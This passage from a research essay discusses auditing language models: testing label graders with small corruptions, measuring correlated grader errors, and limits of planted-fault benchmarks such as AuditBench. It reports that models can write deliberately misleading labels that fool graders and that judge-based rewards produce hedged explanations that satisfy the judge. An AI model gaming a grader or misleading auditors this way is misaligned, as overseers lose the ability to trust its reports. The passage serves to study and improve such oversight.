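Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded claims that a judge model could confirm. Using this reward briefly at the end of training made the explanations more accurate. Using it throughout training made them vague and hedged, so they could satisfy the judge without being much use to an auditor.

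### Smaller hostile tests

A failed audit doesn't show which step failed, but smaller tests can. Near-miss negatives and searches for counterexamples, as in Huang and colleagues' phrase tests, check one label against the target's activations with little effort.

To test the grader instead, researchers can corrupt labels on purpose. The changes should be small, because a grader that rejects random labels can still miss subtler mistakes, such as the swapped medium and high cases in Zhang and Wang's test.

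Small corruptions of real labels would also provide the known wrong labels that the false-agreement formula needs. Suppose researchers take 200 labels that have survived near-miss tests and make each one slightly too broad, for example by changing "'not' after a modal verb" to "negation". Two graders each pass 70 of the corrupted labels, and both pass 50 of the same ones. Then p₁ and p₂ are 0.35, and

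r = (0.25 − 0.35²) / (0.35 × 0.65) ≈ 0.56

If the errors were independent, the graders would jointly pass about 25. Repeating the test with near-miss texts would show how much of the overlap came from easy test items.

These tests concern honest mistakes, but Kim and colleagues cite evidence that language models can also write deliberately misleading labels that score well. A grader that catches a careless change to a label may still miss a change designed to deceive it.

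### Faults that nobody plants

The main limit of all these tests is that they only include faults their makers thought of. Each behaviour in AuditBench has a one-sentence description, so an investigator can find it by arriving at that description. A fault that develops during ordinary training may be a mixture of tendencies with no short description.

Planted faults may also be easier to detect than faults acquired gradually, which might leave a less obvious trace. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow finetuning changes a small, fairly readable part of a model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the most informative activations came before the user's prompt, when the finetuned model had not yet received anything related to its secret.

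Similarity between the models is also a problem. In the audit of the Haiku variant, the target, the investigator and the judge were all Claude models. In AuditBench, Claude investigated Llama models, but a Claude model had written the example conversations used to plant the behaviours in half of the targets, so the investigator may have been looking for flattery as a Claude model would write it. Repeating the audits with an investigator from another company would show how much this similarity affects the results.

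Correlated errors are fairly unlikely to affect the verdict, since the judge only has to compare a guess with the planted fault. They can still affect which faults researchers plant and how the investigator searches. If Claude models treat some bad habit as normal, researchers who use Claude to write the training examples may never plant it, and a Claude investigator may not report it when it finds it in a real audit.

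Planted faults also become less useful as tests once they are public. Anthropic chose Sonnet 4.6 as its investigator because that model had no knowledge of the 2025 audit. Later models may have been trained on descriptions of that audit and of AuditBench, and could then name a planted fault from memory, just as Claude recalled the circuit for Mary and John.
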